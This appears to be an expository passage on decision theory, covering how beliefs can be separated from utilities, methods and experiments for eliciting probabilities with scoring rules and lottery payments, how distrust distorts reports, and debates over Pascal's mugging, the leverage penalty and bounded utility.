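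The usual objection is that these preferences have no clear connection to choice. When the employee compares two lotteries with the same chance of a profit, she can imagine choosing between them with different beliefs from her own. But she may also have to compare a certain profit with no prize to a certain loss with a $100 prize. Nobody could offer her that choice, and Baccelli calls it impossible because an agent acts on one set of beliefs and can't choose between two that conflict. He accepts this drawback and argues that when the agent can't influence the event, any complete solution must use preferences that go beyond choices.

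The method doesn't remove the effect of suspicion either. The third agent values money equally in both states, so the observer will correctly infer from her $45 price that her probability is 0.45. But that is her probability after hearing the offer, and he can't tell that it was 0.6 before.

### When the agent can influence the event

The economist Jacques Drèze looked for a solution in cases where the agent can affect the result. Take the manager who makes the probability of an employee's promotion ¾ when he bets on it and ¼ when he bets against it. To describe him with different probabilities, an observer would have to multiply his utilities by some number k if the employee gets the promotion and by some number m if not, and divide the probabilities by the same numbers. The new probabilities must sum to 1 for both bets:

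¾ ÷ k + ¼ ÷ m = 1

¼ ÷ k + ¾ ÷ m = 1.

The only solution is k = m = 1, so his probabilities are unique. An ordinary bettor has the same probabilities for every bet, so there is only one equation for two unknowns.

Baccelli proves a general version, which requires the agent to have at least as many linearly independent sets of probabilities as there are states. He assumes that using her influence doesn't itself make her worse off and that the relative value of money in different states doesn't depend on the act. The second assumption is weaker than Savage's, but an observer can't verify it from choices either.

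The argument requires only that the probabilities vary with the bet, whatever the reason. It can therefore apply to a maxmin agent, whose worst case varies with the bet even though she can't influence the result. Baccelli concludes that expected utility is more susceptible to this problem than rival theories. But a maxmin agent's set of probabilities may reflect her caution as well as her beliefs, so identifying it may not show how likely she thinks the event is.

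### Treating belief as a separate fact

Another approach treats beliefs as basic instead of deriving them from preferences. Joyce adds to Jeffrey's decision theory the agent's judgements about which of two propositions is more likely, and requires these judgements to cohere with her preferences. Mongin and Baccelli explain that this makes her probabilities unique. For example, if the employee thinks a profit is exactly as likely as drawing a red ball from an urn with 60 red balls out of 100, her probability is 0.6 whatever money is worth to her. She can make this judgement even if nobody has offered her a ticket.

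Mongin and Baccelli object that this breaks with the main tradition of decision theory, which derives both beliefs and desires from preferences alone. Joyce accepts the break because he denies that the rules for rational belief depend on the rules for rational desire. A practical worry is that people may report their beliefs carelessly or dishonestly. Economists have preferred to study choices partly because they want to know which beliefs people are prepared to act on. The decision theorist Robert Nau, whom Baccelli quotes, accepts that true probability makes sense only as a primitive, but adds that it is then "revealed by unsubstantiated verbal reports".

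Some economists avoid the problem by working only with the product of probability and utility, which is enough to predict many choices. That product is also enough for the employee to decide whether to buy the ticket. But it does not help Mr Smith's wife, who wants a surgeon's opinion of the operation, separate from how much he would value money without her.

The dollar-yen example makes it hard to argue that the first two agents don't really differ because they would make all the same bets on the airline. That argument assumes that beliefs are nothing more than dispositions to bet. If betting rates define belief, the agent in the dollar-yen example believes both that the first state has a probability of ⅓ and that its probability is 15/37, unless a convention settles which currency counts. It is more natural to say that her probability is a state of mind, and that her bets are evidence about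 it but don't define it. We would then expect the first two agents to give different answers if a friend asked how likely a profit was, even though they would pay the same price for every ticket.

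## Measuring belief without measuring value

If a friend asks the airline employee how likely the airline is to make a profit, she has no particular reason to think hard or answer honestly. Experimenters therefore often pay people for accurate reports. But a payment that depends on whether the airline makes a profit is itself a bet on the airline, so what money is worth to her can affect her report.

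Kadane and Winkler (1988), in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, describe two ways a person's utilities can distort the probability she reports. If her utility isn't linear in money, her report can be affected by the payments for reporting and by any other stakes she has in the event, such as a job. They studied lotteries, scoring rules, and promissory notes that pay a fixed sum if the event occurs. All three procedures recover her probability if her utility is linear in money, but all three can give a wrong answer if it is nonlinear and she has other stakes in the event.

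Suppose an agent's utility is the logarithm of her total wealth, so an extra dollar is worth half as much to her when she has twice as much money. She thinks an event has a probability of ½. She will have $100 if it occurs and $50 if it doesn't. An extra dollar is then worth 1/100 of a unit if the event occurs and 1/50 if it doesn't. If c is her fair price for a small ticket, as a fraction of what it pays, then

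½ × (1 − c)/100 = ½ × c/50,

which gives c = ⅓. Her utility for total wealth is the same in both states, but an observer who sees only the ticket would think she gives the event a probability of ⅓.

Kadane and Winkler found particularly extreme results in a market at equilibrium, where people's betting rates reveal only the market price. Suppose anyone can buy or sell, for 40 cents, tickets that pay $1 if an event occurs. A woman with $100 and logarithmic utility who believes the probability is 0.6 will buy tickets until she would have $150 if the event occurs and $66.67 if it doesn't. Another ticket is then worth exactly 40 cents to her. A woman with the same wealth and utility who believes the probability is 0.3 will sell tickets until she would have $75 if the event occurs and $116.67 if it doesn't, and she then values another ticket at 40 cents too.

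### Small payments

De Finetti thought that small payments would solve the problem. According to his *hypothesis of rigidity*, the curvature of someone's utility makes no practical difference if the payoffs are small enough. In *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation* (1987), Kadane and Winkler show that small payoffs aren't sufficient, and that the person's wealth, apart from the payments for reporting, must also be independent of the event.

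The agent with logarithmic utility shows why they need it. These are the highest prices she would pay for a ticket, as a fraction of its prize, when her probability is ½:

| Ticket pays | If she has $100 in either case | If she has $100 or $50 |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| $10 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| $1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

As the prize shrinks, the figures in the middle column approach her probability, and those in the last column approach ⅓. Her wealth can be uncertain for other reasons, as long as those reasons are unrelated to the event. The airline employee doesn't meet this condition, however small the ticket.

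### Scoring rules

A *scoring rule* sets a payment for every combination of reported probability and result. The best-known example, the quadratic rule, can pay

100[1 − (r − x)²] dollars,

where r is the report and x is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. If the agent's probability is p, her expected payment is 100[1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²]. This is highest when r = p, so an agent who cares only about her average payment should tell the truth. Theorists call a rule with this property *proper*.

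*Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who thinks a project has a 75% chance of success. A truthful report earns $93.75 if the project succeeds and $43.75 if it fails, or $81.25 on average. A report of 50% earns $75 in either case, so a sufficiently cautious analyst prefers it to the truthful one.

If she can choose any report, her best one satisfies

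r ÷ (1 − r) = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × relative value of money,

where the last term is the value of an extra dollar if the event occurs divided by its value if it doesn't. A report above one half makes her richer if the event occurs, so an extra dollar is worth less to her there, and she lowers her report. If her utility is the square root of the payment, she reports about 69% instead of 75%. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries*, calculate that a milder degree of caution would change a report of 30% to 34%, and one of 70% to 66%.

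The same formula applies to state-dependent utility. The employee who thinks a profit has probability 0.6, but values a dollar less after a profit, reports 0.45, the same probability that her ticket price implied.

If the rule's designer knows how an agent values money, he can adjust the payments. For the agent with square-root utility, he can square the scores and pay $87.89 or $19.14 for a report of 75%, instead of $93.75 or $43.75. Her utilities are then proportional to the original scores, so she should tell the truth. If he doesn't know her utility, no fixed payments will work for everyone. Schlag and van der Weele (2013), in *Eliciting Probabilities, Means, Medians, Variances and Covariances without Assuming Risk Neutrality*, prove this and explain that the designer can base payment on only one observation, the result, but knows neither the agent's belief nor her utility. Liu and Saona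 cite a related result by Nicolas Lambert, that fixed payments can generally reveal only whether someone thinks an event is more likely than not.

Another approach keeps the original rule and corrects the reports. If a participant reports 66% for an event with a known chance of 70%, the experimenter can interpret her 66% for an unfamiliar event as 70% too. This works only if her attitude to money is the same in both cases, so it doesn't correct for what a profit or loss would do to the employee.

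### Paying in chances to win

An experimenter can avoid having to find out how much an agent values different sums by using a single prize and rewarding her with chances to win it. Harrison and colleagues describe a version in which a participant reports the probability that a ball is red. If she reports 30%, the quadratic rule gives her 51 points for a red ball and 91 for a white one. Her points are her percentage chance of winning $50.

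She ends up with either $50 or nothing, so her expected utility depends only on her overall chance of winning. That chance is highest when she tells the truth, however cautious she is about money. To work it out, she has to combine the chance of each colour with the chance of winning if that colour comes up. Many people distort such combined chances, but Harrison and colleagues show that doing so gives her no reason to lie, provided she still prefers a higher chance to a lower one.

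The statistician Cedric Smith published this idea in 1961. Schlag and van der Weele note that Smith said he had adapted it from Savage, who later credited Smith.

The method removes the effect of curved utility, but it works only if the prize is worth the same to the person reporting whether or not the event occurs. If $50 is worth 6/11 as much to the employee after a profit, she will again report 0.45. Kadane and Winkler therefore require that the person have no other stakes in the event. With an $8 prize, the agent who will have $100 or $50 would report about 0.34, although her probability is ½.

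### Random prices

An experimenter can also draw a price at random, as in the method for finding cash equivalents. Healy (2020), in *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects*, recommends presenting this as a list of simple choices, because the usual descriptions are confusing. His lecture notes, *ExpEcon Methods* (2026), include a version for beliefs with 100 rows. On row *n*, the participant chooses between $8 if the event occurs and an *n*% chance of $8. She names the row at which she would switch to the known chance, and a random draw picks the row that counts.

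Suppose she thinks the event has a 60% chance but says she would switch at 50%. If the draw picks row 55, she gets a 55% chance of the prize when she could have had what she considers a 60% chance. On other rows, the lie makes no difference or slightly lowers her chance. She can see that lying never helps without combining any chances, which Healy considers an advantage over scoring rules that reward her with chances to win.

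In both methods, a small lie lowers her overall chance of winning only slightly. A report that is wrong by 10 percentage points lowers it by 1 percentage point under the quadratic rule and by half a point with the list.

The list doesn't solve the problem of state-dependent utility either. The event ticket pays the employee only after a profit, while the known chance could also pay her after a loss, when she values money more, so she switches at 45%.

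### Insurance before the evidence arrives

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a lottery insurance game for cases where utility depends on the event. The players play for lottery tickets before they learn anything relevant. If they play a Nash equilibrium, they afterwards act as if a ticket had the same value in every state and as if everyone had started from the same known probabilities. A scoring rule that pays in lottery tickets can then measure what they have learned since.

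For example, suppose the known starting probability of a profit is ½, and the employee then sees evidence three times as likely after a profit as after a loss. If she has played the game, she should report odds of 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. If she hadn't played, her betting odds of 9/11 would have become 27/11, and she would have reported 71%.

This handles state-dependent utility, but it doesn't show that she privately started from 0.6. Someone who only wants the benefit of her information may not care. Mr Smith's wife might also be satisfied, if surgeons agree on the usual survival rate and she wants to know how her husband's examination of her changes it. But he would have to play the game before examining her, and everyone would have to play it correctly.

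### Betting consistency

*A Separation of Utility and Beliefs through Betting Consistency* (Chateauneuf, Maccheroni and Zank, *Management Science*, 2025) first measures utility without using the agent's beliefs. It does this by finding *midpoints*, sums of money halfway between two others in utility. Its condition, *betting consistency*, is that a midpoint found from bets on one event must also be a midpoint when measured with bets on another.

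One way to find a midpoint is to compare two pairs of bets. Suppose an agent is indifferent between these options:

- $225 if an event occurs and nothing otherwise, or $100 if it occurs and $25 otherwise.
- $400 if it occurs and nothing otherwise, or $225 if it occurs and $25 otherwise.

In both pairs, getting $25 if the event doesn't occur makes up for a smaller prize if it does. The step from $100 to $225 is therefore worth as much to her as the step from $225 to $400, so $225 is the midpoint in utility between $100 and $400. If she thinks another event is less likely, less than $25 will compensate her, but the midpoint should still be $225. After finding enough midpoints to construct her utility scale, an observer can infer her beliefs from her bets. The method also allows beliefs that don't add up as probabilities should, so it can apply to people who are ambiguity-averse.

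The test detects only some kinds of state-dependent utility. If Mr Smith becomes cautious when his wife dies, his midpoint between $100 and $400 is $250 for bets on her survival and $225 for bets on her death, so he fails the test. But if he instead enjoys everything half as much when she dies, his midpoints are the same for both events and he passes. The employee also passes, and the observer will still infer that her probability is 0.45. All these methods except the insurance game ultimately rely on bets on the event itself, so they share this limit.

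### If she distrusts the person who pays her

De Finetti's worry about better-informed opponents is a reason to prefer scoring rules to bets against another person. With a scoring rule, the agent sees every available bet before she makes her report, and nobody can use that report to set odds in their own favor. The quadratic rule also guarantees her $75 if she reports 50%, so she can take part without risking a loss, although suspicion can still change her report.

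But the person who runs the procedure may have chosen the event. Suppose he has seen the airline's accounts and expects the employee to report a 60% chance of a profit. He will owe her $84 if the airline made a profit and $64 if it made a loss, so he saves money by asking her only when it made a loss. If she suspects this, being asked lowers her probability of a profit below 60%, and a proper rule gives her reason to report the lower figure.

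Random prices prevent the experimenter from choosing the odds, but he could still choose which side of the bet the subject takes, because a list of choices usually gives her only a ticket that pays if the event happens. He can instead let her choose which ticket to hold, or toss a coin to decide after fixing the question. As with the colleague's two tickets, letting her choose helps only if he would have done so regardless of what he knew.

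Using an event whose outcome is already publicly fixed prevents a different kind of cheating. Suppose the man who will referee Saturday's match asks the woman how likely a home win is and pays her by the quadratic rule. She thinks the probability is 0.6 if he is honest, but also sees a one-in-four chance that he will overturn whichever result would pay her more. For her, the probability of a home win is therefore 0.45 if she reports more than 50% and 0.7 if she reports less. Her best report is 50%, because he then owes her the same amount either way and has no reason to interfere. The rule is supposed to reveal her belief, but someone who doesn't know about her suspicion would think she was undecided or very cautious about money. If he had asked about last night's match, he could not have changed the result.

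Harrison and colleagues took several precautions against distrust. They drew a numbered ball to determine how many of the 100 balls in a cage would be red, and filled the cage behind a divider. A randomly chosen participant, paid a flat fee, checked that the experimenters followed the procedure. They sealed the numbered ball in an envelope on the wall until everyone had reported, then opened it and counted the balls in public. The experimenters knew how many balls were red, but they would have asked the same question whatever the number.

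These methods can fail if the agent doubts that the person offering the bets will pay. If she thinks he is equally likely to withhold any prize, she has no more reason to lie, though she has less to gain from a careful answer. Uneven doubts distort her report. Suppose she trusts the dice that settle the known chances on Healy's list, but thinks there is a 10% chance that he won't honour a winning ticket on the event. If she believes the event has a 60% chance, she will switch from the ticket to the dice at 54%. Asking about the opposite event can reveal a problem, because with the same doubt she would switch there at 36%, and the two figures add up to only 90%. But an ambiguity-averse person who trusts him completely could give the same answers.

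### Experiments on paid reports

Harrison and colleagues compared payment in money with payment in chances to win a prize. Each participant saw the cage spin and reported how likely a red ball was. The 68 participants in the money group could earn up to $50 directly, while the 70 in the other group earned points that raised their chance of winning a single $50 prize. If people are cautious about money, reports in the money group should be closer to 50%.

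The money group's reports were closer to 50%, at an average distance of 14.2 points compared with 18.7 in the other group (p = 0.02). They were also less accurate, missing the true percentage by an average of 15.2 points compared with 12.8 (p = 0.04). But a second test, which compared the whole distribution of distances from 50%, found no significant difference across all four sessions (p = 0.23). The difference became significant only after the experimenters excluded a session in which the balls were almost evenly split. The method may have reduced the effect of caution, but people still misjudged the cage. In the session with 17 red balls, the average report was about 34% in the money group and 31% in the other.

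Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020), in *Belief Elicitation*, found serious problems with the quadratic rule when it pays in chances to win a prize. When participants had clear information about the payments, more than 40% of reports were false, typically too close to the middle of the scale, and only 15% of participants consistently told the truth. Participants were most truthful when the experimenters withheld the numerical details. The published version, *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2022), also reports that most people didn't choose the supposedly best option when offered the payments directly as a set of choices.

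Danz and colleagues think that participants misperceived the incentives. A participant who feared a rigged draw could also move towards 50% if she saw that reporting 50% gave her the same chance of winning either way, but these results don't show whether anyone did so for that reason. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025) reanalysed the original data and confirmed the bias towards the middle, which supports the statistical analysis but isn't an independent repetition of the experiment.

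To find out whether people misreport deliberately, Healy and John Kagel paired participants, who had to agree on a report and could discuss it in a chat window. In all, 122 people used the list, 122 used the quadratic rule with chances to win, and 63 received no details about the payments. Healy says that asking people for the chance that a fair coin lands heads can make them suspicious, so he considers the chats better evidence than that test alone.

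Working individually, at least 91% of participants in each group correctly reported a 60% chance of drawing red when 12 of 20 marbles were red. On a question whose answer was 50%, 91.5% of the list group, 84.8% of the quadratic-rule group and 93.7% of the group given no details answered correctly. In the chats, ten teams using the quadratic rule and one using the list tried out reports to see how they affected the payment. They did this mostly on questions they couldn't answer, such as one about the capital of Australia. Only one or two teams under either method clearly reported something other than what they believed.

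Healy also ran an online version with about 100 American adults in each of five groups, and didn't find the misreporting that Danz and colleagues found. His participants typed their answers, while those in the earlier study used a slider, and the two studies also presented the questions and payments differently. The difference in results may therefore be due more to the particular screens and instructions than to the quadratic rule itself.

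In another test, Healy used a rule that rewards exaggeration. The chance of winning equals the report if the event occurs and 100% minus the report if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the event is 60% likely has a 52% chance of winning if she tells the truth and a 60% chance if she reports 100%. Preliminary results from just over 30 people include a few more extreme individual reports, but only one person mentioned the advantage of exaggerating in the chats, and their partner dismissed it. If people tell the truth even when lying improves their chance of winning, their truthful answers under a proper rule don't show that the rule made them truthful.

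Other comparisons are mixed as well. Healy's survey of earlier experiments includes one in which the quadratic rule did no better than a flat fee and another in which proper rules produced better forecasts in games. Daniel Banko-Ferran, Valeria Burdea and Jonathan Woon compared the quadratic rule and random prices with simple unpaid questions online. According to 190researchblog's *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, they found that the more complex methods didn't always produce better data. An unpaid question may be good enough for a participant who has no reason to lie, and it gives her no bet to be suspicious of. But most of these tests use events that participants have no stake in, such as marble draws, so the results don't show whether the employee or Mr Smith would answer an unpaid question truthfully.

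Paying for a report can also affect what people do. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) examines questions whose answers depend on the participant's own action. For example, suppose a manager's recommendation can set the probability of a promotion anywhere from ¼ to ¾. If he has no preference about the promotion and the quadratic rule pays him for his forecast, he earns $75 on average by leaving the probability at ½ and reporting that, but $81.25 by raising it to ¾ and reporting that. His report is truthful, but the payment has changed the probability that the experimenter wanted to measure. The experimenter could wait until the manager has made his recommendation before mentioning the forecast, but this is unlikely to work when the manager makes several such decisions, because he will come to expect the question.

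## What linear utility implies when the offer is suspect

An agent's beliefs are easiest to measure when her utility is linear in money, because a scoring rule then gives her no reason to misreport them. If money is also worth the same to her in every state, her fair odds are the same for a $10 prize as for a $10,000 prize. But linearity removes the most familiar reason for turning down a large bet, that losing would hurt more than winning would help. If she turns one down anyway, the reason must lie in her beliefs.

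### Larger stakes

Suppose the woman whose colleague sells tickets on last night's match has linear utility in money. She gives the home team a 60% chance, and each ticket costs half what it pays. If she trusts him, she gains 20 cents on average for every dollar she stakes, so she should stake as much as he will accept.

Linear utility is demanding. *Sleeping Kelly* (2025) discusses a coin toss, due to Ole Peters and Murray Gell-Mann, that adds 50% to the stake on heads and takes away 40% on tails. The average gain is 5% of the stake, so an agent with linear utility would stake everything she owns in every round. After 20 rounds she would have 2.65 times her original money on average, but with ten heads and ten tails she would have only 35% of it. Someone who trusts the coin and still refuses to play this way doesn't have linear utility.

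With a ticket seller, refusing a large bet may have another cause. A colleague who bets $5 may only want to make the match more interesting, but one who wants to bet $5,000 is more likely to know the score. Let S be the stake in dollars, and suppose her odds that a man who sells at this stake has seen the score are S to K. Her probability q that he is informed is then S/(S + K). At these terms she should refuse when q is above ⅓, as the earlier threshold showed, and that happens when S is above K/2. With K = $200, the figures are:

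| Stake | q | Chance of a home win, given the offer | Average gain | Average gain if she trusts him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0.05 | 0.59 | $1.76 | $2 |
| $50 | 0.20 | 0.55 | $4.55 | $10 |
| $100 | 0.33 | 0.50 | $0 | $20 |
| $200 | 0.50 | 0.43 | −$28.57 | $40 |

She would most like to stake about $48, and she refuses anything above $100. An observer who assumes that she trusts the seller will conclude that she dislikes risk. Her choices closely resemble those of a woman who trusts the seller, has $257 and logarithmic utility, and also thinks the home team had a 60% chance. That woman would most like to stake about $51 and also refuses anything above $100.

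The two women would behave differently if a public draw set the stake and the seller had to honour the result. The size of the stake would then be no evidence about the seller, so the suspicious woman should accept every stake or none, while the cautious woman would still stop at $100.

Her suspicion limits her stake only because q keeps rising. If q levelled off at 0.3, she would again accept a bet of any size.

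### Pascal's mugging

The same problem is much harder when a stranger asks for a small payment and promises an enormous benefit. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named it "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. In *Pascal's mugging* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom presents it as a dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to bring back more the next day.

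At first Pascal is suspicious in the same way as the woman with the ticket. He thinks there may be one chance in a thousand of getting 100 livres back, but when the mugger raises the offer to 20,000, he thinks his chance is much lower because he doubts that the man has so much money.

The mugger then offers extra happy days instead, claiming to have magic powers that let him give Pascal any number of them. Pascal's utility is linear in happy days of life and has no upper limit, and the contents of his wallet are worth one such day to him. He thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶) chance that the mugger has these powers and will keep any promise, however generous. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion days. The expected gain is 100 days and the loss is one, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

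Suppose paying costs one unit, the promised benefit is N units, and the agent's credence that she will get it if she pays is c(N). With linear utility, she should pay whenever N × c(N) is more than 1. To refuse every promise, her credence must be below one in a thousand for a promise of a thousand units, below one in a trillion for a promise of a trillion, and so on. If her credence ever stops falling, even at 10⁻¹⁶, some larger promise will be worth paying for.

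Utility can also be linear in other people's lives. This follows from what the LessWrong contributor AlexMennen named the *Linear Utility Hypothesis*, the view that the value of an additional life or experience does not depend on the rest of the universe.

### Can distrust fall fast enough?

Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, replies to Bostrom that Pascal's credence should fall as the promise grows, as it did when the mugger offered 20,000 livres. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* objects that the mugger would use the same magic to produce any number of days, so if he has it, a larger promise is no harder to keep. Pascal should doubt the magic, but that doubt doesn't increase with the number of days promised.

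The size of a promise can still be evidence about whether the person making it is honest. A liar can promise a large amount as easily as a small one, whereas an honest stranger can promise only what he can deliver. Huge promises may therefore come mostly from liars. How much this helps Pascal depends on what he thinks an honest stranger would promise.

Suppose Pascal meets 10 quadrillion such muggers, exactly one of whom will keep his word. If paying each one is a mistake, whatever he promises, then paying them all is also a mistake. By paying them all, Pascal would lose 10 quadrillion happy days and gain whatever the honest one promised. So he can be right to refuse every promise only if he expects an honest mugger to promise less than 10 quadrillion happy days on average.

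He could reasonably believe this about someone with limited means. But suppose he gives a one-in-a-million chance that the mugger is honest and of a more generous kind, one who promises 2 days half the time, 4 days a quarter of the time, 8 days an eighth of the time, and so on. Each possibility adds one day to the average, and there are infinitely many of them, so the average is infinite, as in the St Petersburg gamble. Even this small chance makes Pascal's overall average infinite, so he should pay for some promises. Distrust alone protects him only if he completely rules out honest muggers like this.

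*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends extreme confidence that the mugger is lying or mistaken. It accepts that later evidence could still lead someone to take some long shots if she only assigns large claims lower probabilities, without ruling them out. Being completely certain that the claims are false would prevent this, but then no evidence could ever change her mind.

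Pascal might also fear that the mugger will respond to the payment by taking away a quadrillion happy days instead of granting them. Yudkowsky answers that the two possibilities are very unlikely to cancel exactly. If one is even slightly more probable than the other, multiplying that difference by a large enough N makes it outweigh everything else. An agent who thought the harm slightly more likely would refuse to pay, but she would also give up almost anything to keep the mugger from getting her money.

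A different defence is that paying strangers who make huge promises would encourage more such promises. *Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky): Pascal's Muggle Infinitesimal Priors and Strong Evidence* compares this to robbers, who carry guns because people give money to robbers with guns, and who would carry bananas if people gave money to robbers with bananas. The author would pay if the stranger first tore a hole in the sky, because anyone who can do that has easier ways to get $5 than lying.

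This is sensible advice about ordinary fraud, but it doesn't solve the problem for an agent with linear utility. In the comments, AlexMennen replies that such an agent would accept being cheated repeatedly, because the tiny chance of one honest offer would outweigh all her losses. Another commenter objects similarly, and the author answers that his choice also reflects what similar people would do in other worlds, including the ones he might save. That answer puts enormous numbers on both sides of the calculation.

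The mugger may not need to be trustworthy. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger asks a descendant of Pascal for a pint. His argument relies on plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and on the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect it. Pascal's descendant can check those facts for himself, so it hardly matters whether he trusts the mugger.

### The leverage penalty

In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky (2013) looks for the solution in the agent's prior probabilities instead. A common approach halves a hypothesis's prior probability for each additional bit of information needed to describe it, but he explains why this isn't enough. A hypothesis that takes 332 bits to describe has a prior probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If the stranger's story is that complicated, it might be right to refuse his offer to save 10¹⁰⁰ (a googol) lives. But he could just as easily offer to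 save a googolplex, which is 1 followed by a googol zeros, and no story he could tell would take a googol bits to describe.

The benefits can therefore grow far faster than the probabilities shrink. If an agent adds up her expected utility over increasingly complicated possibilities, the later terms can be larger than the earlier ones, and the sum never converges.

The *leverage penalty* lowers a hypothesis's probability in proportion to the number of people the agent could affect if it were true. Its rationale comes from Robin Hanson. If one decision settles the fate of N people, only a few people can be in a position to make it, so a randomly chosen person has roughly a 1/N chance of being one of them. With this penalty, N × c(N) no longer grows with N. The penalty reflects how improbable it is that the agent, out of so many people, would have such influence. It doesn't depend on the stranger's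 honesty, and would apply equally if he were a close friend.

For large but ordinary numbers, evidence can overcome the penalty. Yudkowsky supposes that about 10⁸⁰ centuries of future life may depend on the roughly 10¹¹ humans who have lived so far. The prior probability of being one of those humans is then around 10⁻⁶⁸. About 226 bits of evidence are enough to overcome that prior, and a person can get far more than that by looking around the room.

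But if the stranger offers to save a googolplex lives, the agent must go on believing that he won't, even after he opens a gap in the sky edged with blue fire. By Yudkowsky's estimate, a century of sensory evidence could never favour one hypothesis over another by more than a factor of 1 followed by 10²⁶ zeros, which is negligible compared with a googolplex. The agent would also have to reject a simple new theory of dark energy that fitted all the observations if it implied that our descendants could number a googolplex. Yudkowsky calls someone who reasons like this a "Pascal's Muggle".

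Her behaviour may be more sensible than her beliefs. If the gap in the sky is a billion times more likely when the stranger is honest, her credence rises from 1/N to a billion divided by N. Multiplying by N gives an expected benefit of a billion lives, so she pays the $5. Her decision depends on the strength of the evidence, and the number he names makes no difference.

Yudkowsky remains uneasy about someone who pays while insisting that the chance of doing any good is almost zero. He says he would instead question whether his prior had been right. He accepts that this is incoherent by strict Bayesian standards, but thinks it excusable in someone who can't work out everything his beliefs imply. He also wants to keep the penalty for complexity, because with a prior of exactly 1/N, an offer to save N lives would have an expected value of one life whatever N is, and the sum over all N would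 still be infinite. He knows of no better proposal, but calls the problem wide open.

### Updating on strong evidence

AlexMennen published his objections to the leverage penalty in December 2017. He first argues that people who refuse to pay don't have such low credences. Suppose the stranger gives overwhelming evidence of his powers, then adds that if he is telling the truth about the lives, some unlikely proposition X is also true. Later, a third party offers a bet on X at good odds. Most people would think they had some special information about X. Someone who still had a credence of about 1/N in the stranger's honesty would ignore what he said about X.

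He also rejects the excuse that people may revise their priors once the evidence arrives. If an agent can imagine the evidence now, she can take it into account now. In his example, she gives a 10⁻¹² chance to seeing the sky open, and if she saw it, she would give the stranger a one-in-a-thousand chance of being honest, so her credence in his honesty today should be at least 10⁻¹⁵. Yudkowsky had considered this argument and replied that only evidence a person actually sees can show that her prior was a mistake, just as a theorem can seem doubtful until someone shows her a helpful lemma. AlexMennen answers that thinking of the lemma is enough to change her mind, so imagining the open sky should be too.

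AlexMennen has the stronger argument on coherence. A person who knows what she would believe after seeing the evidence, and roughly how likely she is to see it, can't also claim a credence of one over a googolplex. Yudkowsky explains in his reply why people might reason this way, but he doesn't show that they should.

The second objection concerns what such a tiny credence means. An agent's fair price for a ticket can reveal an ordinary credence. For a credence of 1/N, the ticket costs one unit and pays N units. This bet measures belief only if N units are worth N times as much as one, and the two writers disagree about whether any good has that property. With prizes of familiar size, bets can't distinguish a credence of one over a googolplex from zero, even after any evidence a person could receive.

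### Choosing a policy in advance

AlexMennen's third objection is that the penalty fails for an agent who chooses a policy before she knows which situation she is in. Suppose there are N copies of her. A powerful stranger will approach one of them without offering any evidence, and will kill all the others unless that copy pays him $5. Every copy follows the same policy, so a policy of paying saves almost N lives. This hypothesis is very unlikely, but it doesn't require her to be the one special person among N, so Hanson's argument gives no reason to put its probability as low as 1/N.

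Commenters replied that she must also consider the cost of paying impostors. There might be N copies of her and no powerful strangers, only the usual few impostors. If one copy in 10 billion meets an impostor, a policy of paying loses $5 N/10¹⁰ times, which is also an enormous number. This possibility is far more probable than the first. AlexMennen agreed that his argument, as stated, had failed.

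In a follow-up post, he argued that the reply doesn't settle the matter either. There might be N² copies of her, N of whom meet an honest stranger who controls N lives, and that possibility outweighs the impostors in the smaller world. But there might also be N² copies who meet only impostors, or N³ copies, many of whom meet honest strangers. Whether she should pay depends on where she stops considering further possibilities. He compared this to the sum 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, whose running total alternates between 1 and 0.

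He therefore withdrew his earlier suggestion that an agent with linear utility should pay. He now thinks the hypothesis gives her no coherent preference about paying, because it assigns no definite expected utility to either policy. He makes an exception for a universe where all experiences share a fixed total amount of importance, but total utility then has an upper limit, and he doubts that we have good reason to believe in such a total.

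### Putting a limit on utility

AlexMennen's own explanation is that people refuse because their utility is *bounded*, meaning that no outcome, however good, is worth more than some fixed amount. For example, suppose a woman values N extra happy days at

u(N) = N ÷ (1 + N/B),

where B is a trillion. A thousand days are worth almost exactly 1,000 units to her, and 2,000 days almost exactly twice as much. A trillion days are worth only half a trillion units, and no number of days is worth a full trillion. If she shares Pascal's credence of 10⁻¹⁶, the mugger's best possible promise is worth less than one ten-thousandth of a happy day, so she keeps her wallet. She doesn't need to believe that larger promises are less likely to be true.

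She also doesn't have to ignore the hole in the sky. If it raises her credence in a promise of a trillion days to one in a billion, the promise is worth about 500 days to her, and she should pay. Her utility is also nearly linear when a decision affects far fewer than B people. If she used a similar formula for birds' lives, she could still pay ten times as much to save 20,000 birds as to save 2,000.

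The mathematician Robert Aumann argued that utility must have a limit. If it had none, a person should give up a long and happy life for a gamble with any chance of survival, however small, provided the prize for surviving was good enough. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* accepts this argument against unbounded utility but notes that a long and happy life might itself have infinite utility, in which case no prize would be worth the gamble.

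### The bound in Savage's theory

Savage's axioms imply that utility is bounded, although he didn't know this when he formulated them. *Utility Theory for Decision Making* (Fishburn, 1970) devotes a section to the result, and Savage added it to the second edition of his book. As *On rereading Savage* (2021) explains, the first six axioms are enough to derive a utility function for acts with finitely many outcomes. Under the seventh, which covers all other acts, an agent who prefers one act to every prize a second act could deliver can't prefer the second act.

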